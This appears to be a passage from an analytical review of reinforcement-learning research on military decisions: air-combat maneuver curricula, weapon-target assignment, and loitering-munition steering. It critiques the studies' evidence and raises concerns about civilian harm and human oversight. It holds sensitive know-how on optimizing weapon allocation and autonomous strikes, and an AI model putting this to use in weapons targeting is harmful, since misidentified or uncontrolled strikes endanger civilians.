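Designers can write the sequence of tasks by hand. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) uses ten stages, because an untrained agent could not learn the full task of chasing a distant, maneuvering target in wind and turbulence. In the first stage the target is close, slow and not accelerating. The agent is tested every 1,000 episodes and moves to the next stage if its interception rate reaches 75 percent.

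Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) went further in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, a study of simulated navigation and robot arms. Their program generates the starting positions itself, working backward from success:

1. It begins with one state in which the robot has already completed the task, such as a key sitting in its lock.
2. It takes short sequences of random actions from there and uses the states it reaches as new starting points.
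3. The robot trains from these starts. The program keeps those from which the robot succeeds sometimes but not always, since they give the strongest learning signal.
4. The program repeats the random actions from the starts it kept, which gradually takes it farther from the goal. It also mixes in some old starts so that the robot doesn't forget them.

Florensa and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer changing the starting states. A policy that is optimal for one distribution of starting states is also optimal for any other that covers the same states. A curriculum can therefore change how often the agent practices from each position without changing the best action there. Most reward shaping lacks this guarantee. But the guarantee applies only to the optimal policy, and a badly chosen curriculum can still leave the agent stuck with a poor one.

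The method relies on three assumptions, and air combat easily satisfies only two. A simulator can reset to any state, and designers can easily construct a position that is almost won. The third assumption is that random actions can lead from the goal to every relevant start and back, which requires that few actions be irreversible. Firing a missile and losing an aircraft are both irreversible. This may be one reason to choose starting angles and distances directly instead of finding them by random flight.

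Teacher-student methods, another approach to automatic curricula, use a teacher program to choose sub-tasks for the agent, which acts as the student. Matiisen and colleagues introduced an influential version. Li, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, class it among methods that look for the tasks on which the agent is improving fastest. In their own version, learning progress on a task is the change in its average total reward between two consecutive evaluations:

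progress = average reward now − average reward before

The program then chooses each task with probability proportional to exp(progress/β), where a smaller β concentrates practice on the fastest-improving tasks. For example, if β is 0.1 and the average reward has risen by 0.3 on one task, stayed level on another and fallen by 0.1 on a third, the program would devote about 94 percent of practice to the first task, 5 percent to the second and 2 percent to the third. Tasks the agent has mastered and tasks it always fails show no progress, so they get little practice.

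### The experiments at China's Air Force Engineering University

A group that includes Zhang Hong-Peng, of China's Air Force Engineering University, applied curricula to air combat, first with sequences designed by hand. *Maneuver Decision-Making For Autonomous Air Combat Through Curriculum Learning And Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zhang and Huang, 2023) compared an angle curriculum, a distance curriculum and a hybrid of the two with ordinary training, using sparse rewards throughout. The work started from the intuition that closer destinations are easier to reach.

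| Curriculum | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Angle | Faster and more stable training, and a better agent |
| Distance | Faster and more stable training |
| Hybrid | Harmed training, because the agent got stuck in a local optimum |

A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, even though a much better policy exists. The hybrid's result suggests that combining two helpful curricula may not improve on either. The same group's later journal article, *Autonomous Maneuver Decision-Making Through Curriculum Learning and Reinforcement Learning With Sparse Rewards* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), describes the hybrid more mildly, as no better than the other two. The abstracts of both papers report only the direction of these effects, so it is hard to judge how much the angle curriculum helped.

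*Maneuver Decision-Making Through Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Without Handcrafted Reward functions* (Zhang, 2023) uses test results to set the difficulty of training. Two simulated aircraft fight with missiles, and the agent learns through self-play with PPO. It sets continuous controls and receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for anything else. A win requires a missile to pass within 30 meters of its target. Earlier studies often counted a win as soon as the target entered the zone where a missile could be launched, even though the target might still be thousands of meters away.

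Difficulty depends on the range of starting angles and distances. Zhang scales both quantities to run from −1 to 1 and begins training in a narrow interval of each. Periodically, the current agent fights 36 randomly chosen past versions of itself. If it wins more than 20 engagements and wins more often than it loses, both intervals widen by 0.1 at each end. Otherwise training continues with the same intervals. This repeats until the intervals cover the full range.

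To test the curriculum, Zhang trained agents with and without it in five independent runs each, with 40 rounds of training per run. The agents with the curriculum won more and drew less often throughout. Their wins fell at first, as the starts became harder, and then rose as the agents improved. Zhang plots these counts but gives no final win rate in the text.

Zhang's ablation supports a narrower claim than his conclusion that agents can't learn effective maneuvers without the curriculum. Each method was tested on starting positions from the range it was using at the time, so the curriculum agents had easier tests early on. Zhang attributes their many early wins to this. The starting positions become comparable only once the curriculum has reached the full range. Even then, each agent fights its own past versions, so a higher win count doesn't establish which agent is stronger. A direct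 match between the two final agents, across all starting positions, would have been a much better test.

The drop in draws is more convincing. In self-play one side's win is the other's loss, and a draw usually means neither missile hit. Fewer draws late in training, when the starts are hard, therefore suggest that the agents learned to hit their targets. With this amount of training, the curriculum probably helped a lot. But five runs of 40 rounds are weak evidence that ordinary training can never work, since longer runs might have succeeded.

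Zhang also reports that the agents learned to attack first and then move away, which makes them harder to hit, although they received no specific reward for retreating. His abstract mentions simulation experiments in which trained agents track, attack and escape, but the experiments section of the preprint contains only the ablation. The journal version, *Maneuver Decision-Making through Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning without Handcrafted Reward Functions* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), again describes the maneuvers as rational and interpretable. Neither abstract gives a win rate against an independent opponent.

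It is also unclear how much the automatic part contributed. Zhang's method widens the angle and distance ranges together, which sounds similar to the hybrid curriculum that had done badly a few months earlier. Widening them only after the agent passes a test may have solved the problem, but the ablation compares the method only with no curriculum, so the simple angle curriculum might have done just as well.

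### What the designers still decide

Zhang's claim to have avoided handcrafted rewards is literally accurate, because the reward has no terms for angle, distance or altitude. But the designers still need knowledge of air combat outside the reward, for instance to judge which starting positions are easy. Zhu and colleagues had already objected that curricula, like shaping, rely too much on prior knowledge of the task and can push the policy in a poor direction.

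Designers also choose the pass mark. If the agent fights each of its 36 past versions once, it needs at least 21 wins, or 58 percent, to pass. If there were no draws, an agent no better than its past versions would pass by luck about one time in five. A lower mark would move the agent to harder starts before it was ready, and a higher one could keep it from ever advancing.

Designers also choose the opponents. Zhang used self-play, while *Dynamic and adaptive learning for autonomous decision making* (2025) trains agents for combat beyond visual range against progressively harder opponents. These opponents vary more than the agent's own past versions would, but designers have to supply them and decide which are harder.

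The rules for ending an engagement also contain tactical judgments. In Zhang's simulator, a missile automatically misses if the target is more than 60 degrees off the aircraft's nose at launch, which discourages such shots much as a penalty would. The engagement ends as soon as one aircraft is hit, so a missile already flying toward the winner cannot hit it. If both missiles miss or 100 seconds pass, the engagement is a draw. Scoring a draw as 0 makes the agent indifferent between a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing, a gamble that many commanders would refuse.

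The method is still useful despite these choices, because a range of starting positions is easier to describe than good flying. Badly chosen early starts may also do less lasting damage than a badly chosen reward term, since later training from the full range can still correct the policy. The reward term keeps training the agent toward the wrong behavior until someone removes it.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Learning-based Simulation of UAV Air Combat Under Sparse Rewards*, train their agent on a curriculum of increasingly difficult lessons in attack, defense and then both together. Despite the "sparse rewards" in the title, the agent does not learn from results alone, because it also receives a reward based on expert knowledge. It chooses from a fixed list of actions, which is a further aid. They report that the agent beat a rule-based system and other learning methods,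 but its success can't be attributed to the curriculum alone.

### Failed engagements and unwinnable starts

Another way to cope with rare wins is to learn more from failures. *Air combat joint strategy learning based on a dual-loop framework* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses hindsight experience replay to train decisions about when to launch a missile. The general technique relabels a failed attempt as though its actual result had been the goal, so the agent can learn from it as a success. Maneuvering and launching are trained separately, although the agent makes both decisions together in an engagement. The paper reports a higher win rate than other leading methods against opponents that included a self-play agent and a scripted program, but the abstract gives no figures.

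In other recent work, researchers keep the dense rewards and try to manage their conflict with sparse ones. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A preference-based Reinforcement Learning method of maneuver decision-making in air combat*, argue that dense and sparse rewards can favor different behavior, and that fixed weights make the best policy harder to learn. Their method adapts the weights, so designers don't have to find one permanent balance, but they still have to write the dense terms.

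No curriculum can teach an agent to win from a position where winning is impossible. Li and colleagues' definition of the problem allows for tasks that the agent will never master. They trained a four-legged robot to walk at different speeds and over different ground. When they chose tasks uniformly, the robot spent much of its practice on tasks it always failed, which taught it little. A simple hand-written curriculum did well at low speeds, but once the curriculum introduced higher speeds, failed attempts dominated the training data and performance on the easier tasks fell sharply. Choosing tasks by learning progress avoided this, because practice shifted back to easier tasks when the robot stopped improving on the hardest ones. The final policy let a real robot move at 2.5 meters per second over stairs, slopes and gravel.

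Some starting positions in air combat are unwinnable, such as directly in front of an enemy that is ready to fire. A single pass mark for the whole range of starts doesn't account for them. If each past version fought once in one of Zhang's tests, the agent would need to win 21 of 36 engagements before the range could widen. If a third of the starts were unwinnable, it would have to win 21 of the remaining 24, and if half were unwinnable, it could never pass. The range can also widen too early, since an agent can pass while losing every time from the same few positions.

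Choosing starting positions by learning progress might help, but it works best when the reward reflects small improvements, as walking speed does. If an agent gets only wins, losses and draws, a position it is slowly learning to win from can look the same as a hopeless one until the agent first wins from it.

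## How does a network learn to assign weapons to targets?

In weapon-target assignment, even a single choice can be hard because the best use of one weapon depends on how all the others are used. This differs from maneuvering, which is hard to learn because a win depends on a long series of choices. Mathematicians had worked on the assignment problem for decades before anyone tried a neural network, so a learned policy has to compete with established methods, some of them very good.

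### The classical problem

*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) traces the problem to a 1958 article by Manne. In its defensive form, every incoming threat j has a value Vⱼ, the damage it will do if it gets through. The probability that weapon i stops threat j is pᵢⱼ. The decision xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i engages threat j and 0 if it doesn't. The aim is to

minimize Σⱼ Vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

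where no weapon may engage more than one threat. The product is the chance that a threat survives everything fired at it, so two interceptors that each work half the time leave a threat with a 25 percent chance of getting through. This assumes that interceptors fail independently of each other, which would be wrong if the same decoy could fool both.

Suppose two threats are approaching, the first worth 10 and the second worth 6. Interceptor A stops the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.7. For interceptor B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. Sending A to the first threat and B to the second leaves an expected damage of 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.8. The table gives the expected damage for all four ways of using both interceptors, both in this case and when the second threat is worth only 3.

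| Plan | Expected damage, second threat worth 6 | Expected damage, second threat worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A to the first, B to the second | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| A to the second, B to the first | **5.8** | 4.9 |
| Both to the first | 6.8 | **3.8** |
| Both to the second | 11.4 | 10.7 |

Sending the better interceptor, A, to the bigger threat and B to the second is never the best plan, whatever the second threat is worth, because B hardly ever stops that threat. If the second threat is worth less than about 4.6, both interceptors should go to the first. If it is worth between about 4.6 and 100, A should take the second threat and B the first. People have to set these values, since testing the interceptors cannot supply them, and in this example the values determine whether either interceptor is sent against the second threat.

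A common shortcut picks the weapon-threat pair that reduces expected damage the most, then repeats with the remaining weapons. This greedy rule is optimal when all the weapons are equally good against any given threat. In the example, the rule first sends A to the first threat, after which B reduces expected damage by the same amount whichever threat it is sent to. The resulting expected damage is 6.8, which is 17 percent more than necessary. When the second threat is worth 3, the same rule finds the best plan.

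### Static and dynamic versions

The example is static, meaning all the weapons are committed at once. Lloyd and Witsenhausen showed in 1986 that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every case without computing time growing explosively with the size of the problem. That result concerns the worst case, and many particular problems are much easier.

*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* studies the dynamic version of weapon-target assignment, in which the defender observes the surviving threats after each round of fire and revises the allocation.

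Seeing the result of one shot before firing the next can change which weapon should fire first. Suppose the second threat is worth 3 and there is time to fire one interceptor, see the result and then fire the other. The best plan is to fire B at the first threat, then fire A at the second threat if B hits or at the first if B misses. Expected damage falls from 3.8 to 2.5. Firing A first would reduce it only to 3.3, because B is a poor interceptor to keep for the second shot.

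A program that solved a new static problem at each moment would miss this plan, because an unfired interceptor is worth nothing in a static problem and the program would fire both immediately. Finding the better plan means considering every possible result of every shot, and with dozens of weapons and threats there are far too many. Reinforcement learning can approximate it by training a value function to estimate how much a saved interceptor is worth. The idea is older than deep learning. *Artificial Intelligence in Combat Decision-making* (Oh, Byeon and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2000 that applied neuro-dynamic programming, an early name for this kind of learning, to missile defense.

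### Output heads and coordination

A deep Q-network that scored every joint plan for ten weapons and ten targets would need about 26 billion outputs. With only 64 units in the previous layer, the output layer alone would contain more than 1.6 trillion weights.

Splitting the decision across output heads avoids this. Shared layers process the situation and feed ten separate heads, one for each weapon. Each head produces 11 scores, one for each of the ten targets and one for holding fire, so the network has 110 outputs. The agent takes the highest-scoring option from each head.

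The heads coordinate poorly because each scores its own weapon's options without information about the other heads' choices. In the two-interceptor example, with the threats worth 10 and 6, suppose each head learns early in training, while the other is still choosing at random. Expected damage averages 6.3 when B targets the first threat and 9.1 when it targets the second, so B's head learns to choose the first. A's head does too, because its averages are 6.8 and 8.6. Both interceptors then go to the first threat, and the expected damage is 6.8, although 5.8 was possible.

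More training can correct this, because once B reliably takes the first threat, A's head can learn that the second is better. But heads can also get stuck. If A takes the first threat and B the second, switching B alone leaves the damage unchanged and switching A alone raises it to 11.4. Only switching both lowers it, to 5.8, and neither head can do that alone.

One partial remedy is a mask, which removes options before the agent chooses. A mask can rule out an empty launcher, a target out of range or a threat that no longer exists. A 2026 Chinese method for defending against mixed drone swarms, *基于强化学习的反异构无人机集群协同目标分配方法*, uses masks to screen the available interceptors and avoid assigning several to the same drones. But a mask reliably enforces its rule even when the rule is wrong. When the second threat in the example is worth 3, the best plan is to send both interceptors to the first. A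 strict ban on assigning two interceptors to one threat would raise the expected damage from 3.8 to 4.4.

A more general remedy is to assign weapons one at a time, adding each decision to the network's input before it makes the next. The network makes ten choices among 11 options, and each can depend on the earlier ones, so it can represent any coordinated plan. However, it has to run ten times for each allocation, and a bad early choice limits the later ones.

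Output heads are easy to confuse with attention heads, which many of the same networks contain. An attention layer compares the items in its input, such as interceptors and drones, and calculates how much each should draw on information about the others. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different learned weights, and the layer combines their results and passes them on. Attention heads don't choose targets. The term "multi-head" in a paper's title can refer to either kind.

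### RL4WTA

The best-known multi-head assignment model is RL4WTA, which Li, He and colleagues (2023) presented in *Weapon-Target Assignment Strategy in Joint Combat Decision-Making*. Its output heads estimate Q-values separately to break up the joint decision, and a mask leaves only the actions that satisfy the constraints in the current situation. Li and colleagues say that the heads make the model more efficient and that the mask reduces uncertainty during training.

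RL4WTA first turns the dynamic problem into static ones. This makes the problem easier to solve but can remove foresight, the main reason for using reinforcement learning here. Whether RL4WTA keeps any foresight depends on whether its reward penalizes using up weapons.

According to the paper's abstract, the model found satisfactory solutions in both small and large scenarios, and was more adaptable and computationally efficient than traditional optimization algorithms. The abstract doesn't give the sizes of the scenarios, the algorithms used for comparison or the size of the differences. The reported advantages don't include better assignments. RL4WTA is therefore a useful example of the multi-head design, but weak evidence that learning improves on other methods.

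### A graph network for missile defense

Oh and colleagues, at Seoul National University and the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, simulate missile fights between ships and between truck-mounted launchers on land. Every four seconds, the agent picks one incoming threat to engage, or does nothing. The agent learns to make this choice, but a rule based on distance selects the interceptor.

The agent's input includes a graph whose nodes are the defender, the threats and the interceptors already in flight. Links connect related nodes, such as an interceptor and the threat it is chasing, or an enemy ship and the missiles it has launched. A graph neural network combines each node's information with its neighbors', so the description of a threat includes whether an interceptor is already on its way. A single small network then scores each threat in turn, so the number of outputs isn't fixed and the agent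 can handle a different number of threats without retraining.

The group trained both models using PPO, with one defender against three enemies. Training took about 33 hours for the naval model and 47 for the ground model. The group then tested the agents in new scenarios, including some with several friendly ships. The table shows how often the defenders survived without being hit.

| Scenario | Learned policy | Best rule tuned by a genetic algorithm | Best random policy | Best fixed rule |
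|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, one defender | 31% | 23% | 14% | 2% |
| Naval, one defender | 75% | 67% | 44% | 11% |
| Naval, several defenders, relatively few enemies | 99% | 95% | 89% | 67% |
| Naval, several defenders, relatively many enemies | 91% | 86% | 69% | 47% |

The fixed rules, such as always preferring the nearest or fastest threat, did much worse than choosing at random, so beating them means little. They may have kept firing at the same threat while earlier interceptors were still on their way to it. The tuned rules, which choose threats with probabilities based on distance, speed or engagement range, are a better comparison. A genetic algorithm optimized these rules through repeated variation and selection. The learned policy beat them by four to eight percentage points. Each scenario had at least 1,200 test engagements, so luck in the tests is an unlikely explanation.

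Oh and colleagues attribute the smaller gap in fights with several ships to the complexity of multi-unit decisions. But in one of those scenarios the tuned rule already survived 95 percent of the time, which left little room to improve. The learned policy cut failures there from 5 percent to 1 percent, its best result by that measure. The group acknowledges that its method does not address cooperation between units.

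In the same simulator, the new method passed 70 percent survival in training, while an actor-critic method from an earlier study leveled off at about 40 percent. Deep Q-learning and its newer variants stayed at their initial 10 percent, which may mean they were badly adapted to the task, even though the researchers tried five groups of settings for each method. The tests without the graph network are more informative because they change only one part of the researchers' own design. Every version with a graph network did better than the version without one, and two layers worked better than three.

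The baselines don't include an optimizer that plans the assignment. Solving the full simulation exactly would be impractical, since hits are random and the defender can't see everything. But the group could have estimated the hit probabilities and rerun a static optimizer every four seconds. Without that comparison, the experiment shows an advantage only over simple rules and some other learned policies.

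The choice of objective also affects which plan is best. Oh and colleagues maximize the probability of surviving without a hit, partly because the value of destroyed targets is hard to assess in a real battle. This avoids assigning a value to each threat, but it is still a judgment about what matters. In the two-threat example, sending A to the second threat and B to the first gives a 42 percent chance of stopping both. Sending both interceptors to the first gives no chance, since the second gets through. A defender who counts only complete survival would therefore split the interceptors this way, even when the second threat is worth 3 and sending both to the first would reduce expected damage.

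The training reward differs slightly from this objective. The agent gets one point for every threat it intercepts and a bonus for intercepting all of them. Oh and colleagues argue that as the bonus grows without limit, policies rank in the same order by this reward as by survival. But in practice they used a finite bonus and adjusted its size to keep training numerically stable.

If the bonus is too small, training can favor a policy under which the defender survives less often. Suppose 20 missiles attack. One policy stops all of them half the time and 10 otherwise, while a second stops all of them 40 percent of the time and 19 otherwise. With a bonus of 20, the first policy earns 25 points on average and the second earns 27.4. With a bonus of 100, the first earns more.

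The trained ground agent used its long-range interceptors heavily in the first two minutes and still had about 95 percent of its short-range ones at the end. Oh and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate layered defense. The rule that selects interceptors by distance probably explains part of it, since few threats reach short range when most are stopped far away.

### Fifty drones and four weapons

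*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) trains an agent to defend three zones, worth 2, 5 and 10, against a swarm of 50 explosive drones. The agent controls four ground weapons, each of which has to turn toward a drone before firing and then needs half a second to recharge. It chooses a target for each weapon separately, which requires 200 network outputs instead of the 6.25 million it would need with one for each combination of targets.

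The reward is zero until a drone hits a zone. Then the agent loses points equal to the drone's explosive power times the zone's value, scaled by the worst damage the swarm could do. This is close to the classical objective, but the agent learns from damage in the simulation and doesn't need the hit probabilities in advance. Training lasted 80 million steps. A mask that removed destroyed or crashed drones made PPO learn about ten times faster.

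Over 500 simulated attacks, the agent let through 40.7 percent of the possible damage on average, compared with 52.1 percent for a hand-written rule. That is 22 percent less damage. The agent also kept its weapons locked onto targets 67 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the rule.

As printed, the hand-written rule has a serious problem because it gives less weight to more valuable zones. It divides a drone's distance from each zone by the zone's value and radius, adds up the results, and treats the drones with the lowest totals as the most urgent. The distance to the least valuable zone counts ten times as much as the distance to the most valuable one, and a drone about to hit the zone worth 2 ranks ahead of an identical drone about to hit the zone worth 10. The rule also ignores where each weapon is pointing, so it may waste time turning weapons back and forth.

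The released code may differ from the printed formula, but if the formula is accurate, much of the 22 percent could come from the weakness of the rule. A greedy rule that considered expected damage and aiming time would have been a much better test. Palmas lists a greedy rule roughly like this among those in common use, but reports results only for the agent, the flawed rule and random choice.

Palmas also claims that the agent can adapt to different densities and layouts without retraining. The experiment doesn't test this, because every attack had 50 drones and the same zones and weapons in the same places. Only the drones' paths, speeds, sizes and explosive power varied. The zones' values were also fixed, and the agent didn't observe them. If a commander decided that the least valuable zone now mattered most, perhaps because people had taken shelter there, an optimizer would only need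 the new value, while the agent would keep following the old priorities until someone retrained it.

### Predicting first, then optimizing

A network can learn just the quantities that go into the decision and leave the assignment to an optimizer. *Strategic and Robust Task Allocation for Combat Objectives in Adversarial Multi-Agent Environments* (Peché, Matveev and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach in a commercial video game, *World of Tanks: HEAT*. Two teams of ten vehicles fight over three to five bases, and the system assigns a base to each computer-controlled vehicle every three seconds.

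A network trained on about 22,500 recorded battles predicts what would happen if a given vehicle went to a given base. Its attention heads relate the vehicles to each other, and separate output heads predict outcomes such as whether the vehicle would survive, how long it would take to arrive and how much it would contribute. The training is ordinary supervised learning from what happened to human players, although nobody can observe what would have happened had a player gone to a different base.

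The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds hand-written terms such as distance, and gets a score for each pairing of vehicle and base. An optimizer then finds the assignment with the highest total score without exceeding the number of vehicles each base can take. It can do this exactly and quickly because the total is a plain sum of the scores. The classical weapon-target problem is harder because a second weapon on the same target adds less to the total than the first.

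In live tests, the complete system won 68.5 percent of 410 battles against the game's existing method, which sends each vehicle to the nearest base. However, the optimizer's contribution is unclear. A version that assigned vehicles greedily using only the network's scores won 65.8 percent of 400 battles, and a version that gave the same scores to the optimizer won 63.5 percent. Differences of this size could easily be chance, as Peché and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that an optimizer given inaccurate scores may find the assignment that is best according to those scores but not in the actual battle. The same can happen with any exact weapon-target solver that relies on inaccurate hit probabilities.

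Peché and colleagues chose not to use reinforcement learning because they had only recordings of past battles and no safe place for an agent to explore. They also wanted firm limits on the assignments, which are easier to enforce and inspect in an optimizer. Designers can see why a vehicle went to a given base and change the weights by hand. These weights are similar to the values in the classical problem. The team says the weights reflect its own judgments and may not be optimal.

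Militaries could divide the work in a similar way, although a game is very different from a battle and its players lose nothing by dying. A network would estimate the chance that an interceptor stops a particular threat, while the values, the limits and the final calculation would remain visible. The system would still need a way to plan ahead, because Peché and colleagues' optimizer plans only one step at a time.

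### When does learning beat a solver?

For a static problem with known probabilities, a learned policy can at best equal an exact solver that has time to finish. In *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2007) solved cases with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets optimally, and found almost optimal plans for up to 200 of each within a few seconds. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) present a newer exact method, branch-price-and-cut, in *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut*. This type of method divides the problem into branches, considers promising combinations of weapons only as needed, and adds constraints to rule out fractional answers such as half an interceptor.

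This makes some claims for learning look dated. In *An Intelligent Algorithm for Solving Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) motivate their learned method by the slow speed, heavy computation and low accuracy of traditional algorithms for the dynamic problem. The claim about speed is open to question, since in Peché and colleagues' much smaller problem, calculating the scores and running the optimizer took about 6 milliseconds, while running the neural network took about 17.

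Speed can still be an advantage. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike*, Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro (2023) trained a policy to assign attacking missiles to targets so as to destroy as much target value as possible. They report that its plans came close to those from an integer-programming benchmark and that it computed them 1,000 times faster. This matters for missiles in their last moments of flight, when an optimal plan could come too late to use. They also varied the number of weapons and targets, the targets' values and the chance of interception during training, so the policy learned from more than one situation.

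But simple heuristics are fast too. With ten weapons and ten targets, the greedy rule needs at most 550 comparisons, which a computer does in a tiny fraction of a second. A learned policy has to produce better plans than the best quick heuristic to justify its training, and a comparison with a slow solver can't show whether it does. Researchers are also still developing greedy methods, and *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) proposes a communication-efficient one for several agents.

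*A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) reports that its model, ARFA, outperforms selected exact and heuristic algorithms. No method can find a better plan than an exact algorithm that runs to completion on the same problem, so ARFA must have beaten the exact algorithms either on speed or in cases where they stopped early or solved a simplified version. The abstract doesn't specify which.

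The case for learning is strongest in the dynamic problem, where arrivals are uncertain, sensors are imperfect and ammunition is limited. Exact planning is usually impractical there, and repeatedly solving static problems ignores the value of waiting. Oh and colleagues' results fit this argument, as do Palmas's to a lesser extent. But neither study compares its agent with a good optimizer that replans after every observation, or with one that also penalizes using up interceptors, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from learning and how much from replanning often.

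### What the objectives leave out

The classical formula counts the damage from threats that get through but not harm from the defense itself, such as debris falling on a town or an interceptor hitting the wrong aircraft. The reward in the drone study and the survival objective used by Oh and colleagues also omit this harm, so optimizing either one, whether by training an agent or with an exact solver, does not discourage it.

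These studies also assume that every object on the list is hostile. Palmas includes sensor errors, so the agent sometimes misjudges a drone's size or explosive power, but it never encounters a bird, a friendly drone or a civilian aircraft. Palmas leaves decoys for future work. The agent can't hold fire, because it has to pick a drone for each weapon at every step. Oh and colleagues' agent can choose to do nothing, but this earns a reward only by saving interceptors for later.

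Accounting for a possible mistake can change the best plan. In the earlier example, the two threats were worth 10 and 6. If there is a 10 percent chance that the second is an airliner, and shooting down an airliner counts as a loss of 50, sending interceptor A to the second object and B to the first has an expected loss of 9.1. Sending both to the first has an expected loss of 6.2, so it is better to leave the uncertain object alone. Without the penalty for shooting down an airliner, the best plan would include firing at it.

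Someone would have to choose the 50 and estimate the 10 percent. A single penalty would also be far cruder than the proportionality judgment the law of war requires. A mask could forbid fire at anything not identified as hostile, and it would work equally well with a network or an optimizer. But it would depend entirely on correct identification.

Palmas intends the agent to advise a human operator, who would approve or change its recommendations. Lee, Eom and colleagues also present their system as support for commanders in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Weapon-Target Assignment to Support Military Decision-Making*. In Palmas's simulation, a drone flying straight to the center of the most valuable zone needs about 5 seconds at the highest speed and about 16 at the lowest. An operator could hardly check 50 objects in that time, and would mostly have to decide in advance whether to trust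 the agent's ranking.

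## What has reinforcement learning been shown to do for loitering munitions?

Most published work on loitering munitions starts after weapon-target assignment, once each weapon has a target. Researchers have trained agents to steer a simulated munition around obstacles, hit a ground target or chase another aircraft. There are few studies, and many report success without giving a success rate.

### Flight, recognition and the decision to strike

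*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) compares loitering munitions with drones and missiles. A loitering munition can wait in the air like a drone and use sensors to search for a target, so its operator doesn't have to know at launch exactly when or where it will strike. Like a missile, it destroys itself in the attack. Israeli companies began developing early models in the 1980s to attack air-defense radars. These were large, and the best known weighs about 130 kilograms. Since the early 2010s, manufacturers have moved toward models that a soldier can carry. Price estimates for one of these, the American Switchblade 300, range from $6,000 to about $50,000.

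Calling a munition "autonomous" may mean that its flight (following a route, circling an area and avoiding obstacles), its target recognition, or the decision to strike is automated. Designers can automate any of these without the others, as three munitions from Bode and Watts's catalogue show.

| Munition | Flight | Recognition | Decision to strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Israel) | Flies itself to an area and circles | Compares radar signals with preset frequency bands | Can be automatic once a signal matches |
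| Harop (Israel) | Flies itself to a holding area, but the operator can redirect it | Operator picks out the target on video | Operator, who can also call off the attack |
| Switchblade 300 (US) | Onboard computer flies, and tracks a target even if it moves | Operator watches video; some descriptions also mention recognition software | Operator designates the target |

Harpy can automate the most, although it is unclear whether any military has used it without supervision. It needs no machine learning, because few other objects produce the signal a radar transmits, so a list of frequencies is enough to identify one. Harop is newer but leaves more to its operator. A weapon may therefore be highly autonomous without machine learning, or use machine learning and still leave the decision to strike to a person.

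### Steering in a game engine

The most direct attempts to apply reinforcement learning to loitering munitions come from a group at South Korean universities. In *DDPG-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Loitering Munition Mobility Control* (2022), Lee, Yun and colleagues built a virtual battlefield in Unity, a commercial game engine, and trained an agent to fly a munition into a single ground target. The abstract concludes that the munition could hit its target exactly, but it gives no number of attempts or failures. Because there was only one target, the task mainly tests flying and does not test whether the agent can choose the right target.

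Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) added obstacles in *Situation-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Nonlinear Mobility Control*. They trained their agent in simulation because data from real battlefields is generally unavailable. The simulated drone sensed obstacles with Raycast, a Unity function that projects an imaginary line from a point and returns the first object it hits and the distance to that object. Several lines in different directions can give an agent a rough picture of what lies ahead. The agent used this information to change course in flight. The group compared it with "linear" controllers, which apparently flew in straight lines.

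The agent did better than these controllers in what Lee and colleagues call a visualization-based evaluation. Pictures of flight paths can show that an agent avoided particular obstacles, but they are poor evidence of how often it crashes unless they cover many layouts that the researchers chose before seeing the results. Even 20 flights in a row without a crash would be consistent with a true crash rate of nearly 14 percent.

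A later journal version of the study, by Lee, Jung and Park, adds that the agent's average performance was nearly twice that of other algorithms when the obstacle density was 50 percent. The abstract doesn't define performance, which could mean the average reward or the share of flights that reached the target. If it means the share of flights, the result could be an improvement from 45 to 90 percent, or one from 5 to 10 percent, which would leave a munition that nearly always fails.

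Straight-line flight is also a weak baseline in a field of obstacles. If half the squares on a map were blocked at random, a straight route across five of them would be clear only about 3 percent of the time. Outperforming this baseline mostly shows that the agent has learned to turn. A comparison with a good conventional method for planning a path around obstacles would show whether learning added anything. The journal abstract refers to "other mobility control algorithms" but doesn't name them.

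Raycast also makes sensing easier than it would be on a real aircraft. By default, it returns exact distances, unaffected by smoke, glare or sensor noise, and can identify the object it hits. Relying on this information could widen the sim-to-real gap. The 2022 studies are reasonable evidence that standard algorithms can learn to steer a simulated munition, but they don't establish how reliably the algorithms do so.

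### Munitions that chase other aircraft

In *Loitering Munition Interception Decision-Making Technology Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Cai and colleagues (2025) at China's Beihang University trained a loitering munition to intercept other uncrewed weapons. They were looking for a cheaper alternative to the usual defense, a missile that costs far more than the munition it destroys, and a second loitering munition could be one.

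The group built a three-dimensional scenario and used deep Q-learning to train the interceptor's maneuver decisions. In tests against several evasion strategies, the trained model could adjust its maneuvers in flight to track and intercept targets. An evading aircraft is harder to hit than a fixed point on the ground, so the test is more demanding in that respect than the one in the first Korean study. But the abstract contains no interception rate and no mention of a comparison with a conventional controller. It is also unclear whether the agent was trained against the same evasion strategies used in the tests.

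The economic argument depends on the missing hit rate. Suppose a missile costs ten times as much as an interceptor drone and hits 90 percent of the time. A drone that hit only 9 percent of the time would cost just as much per successful interception, and many more attackers would get through while the defenders kept trying.

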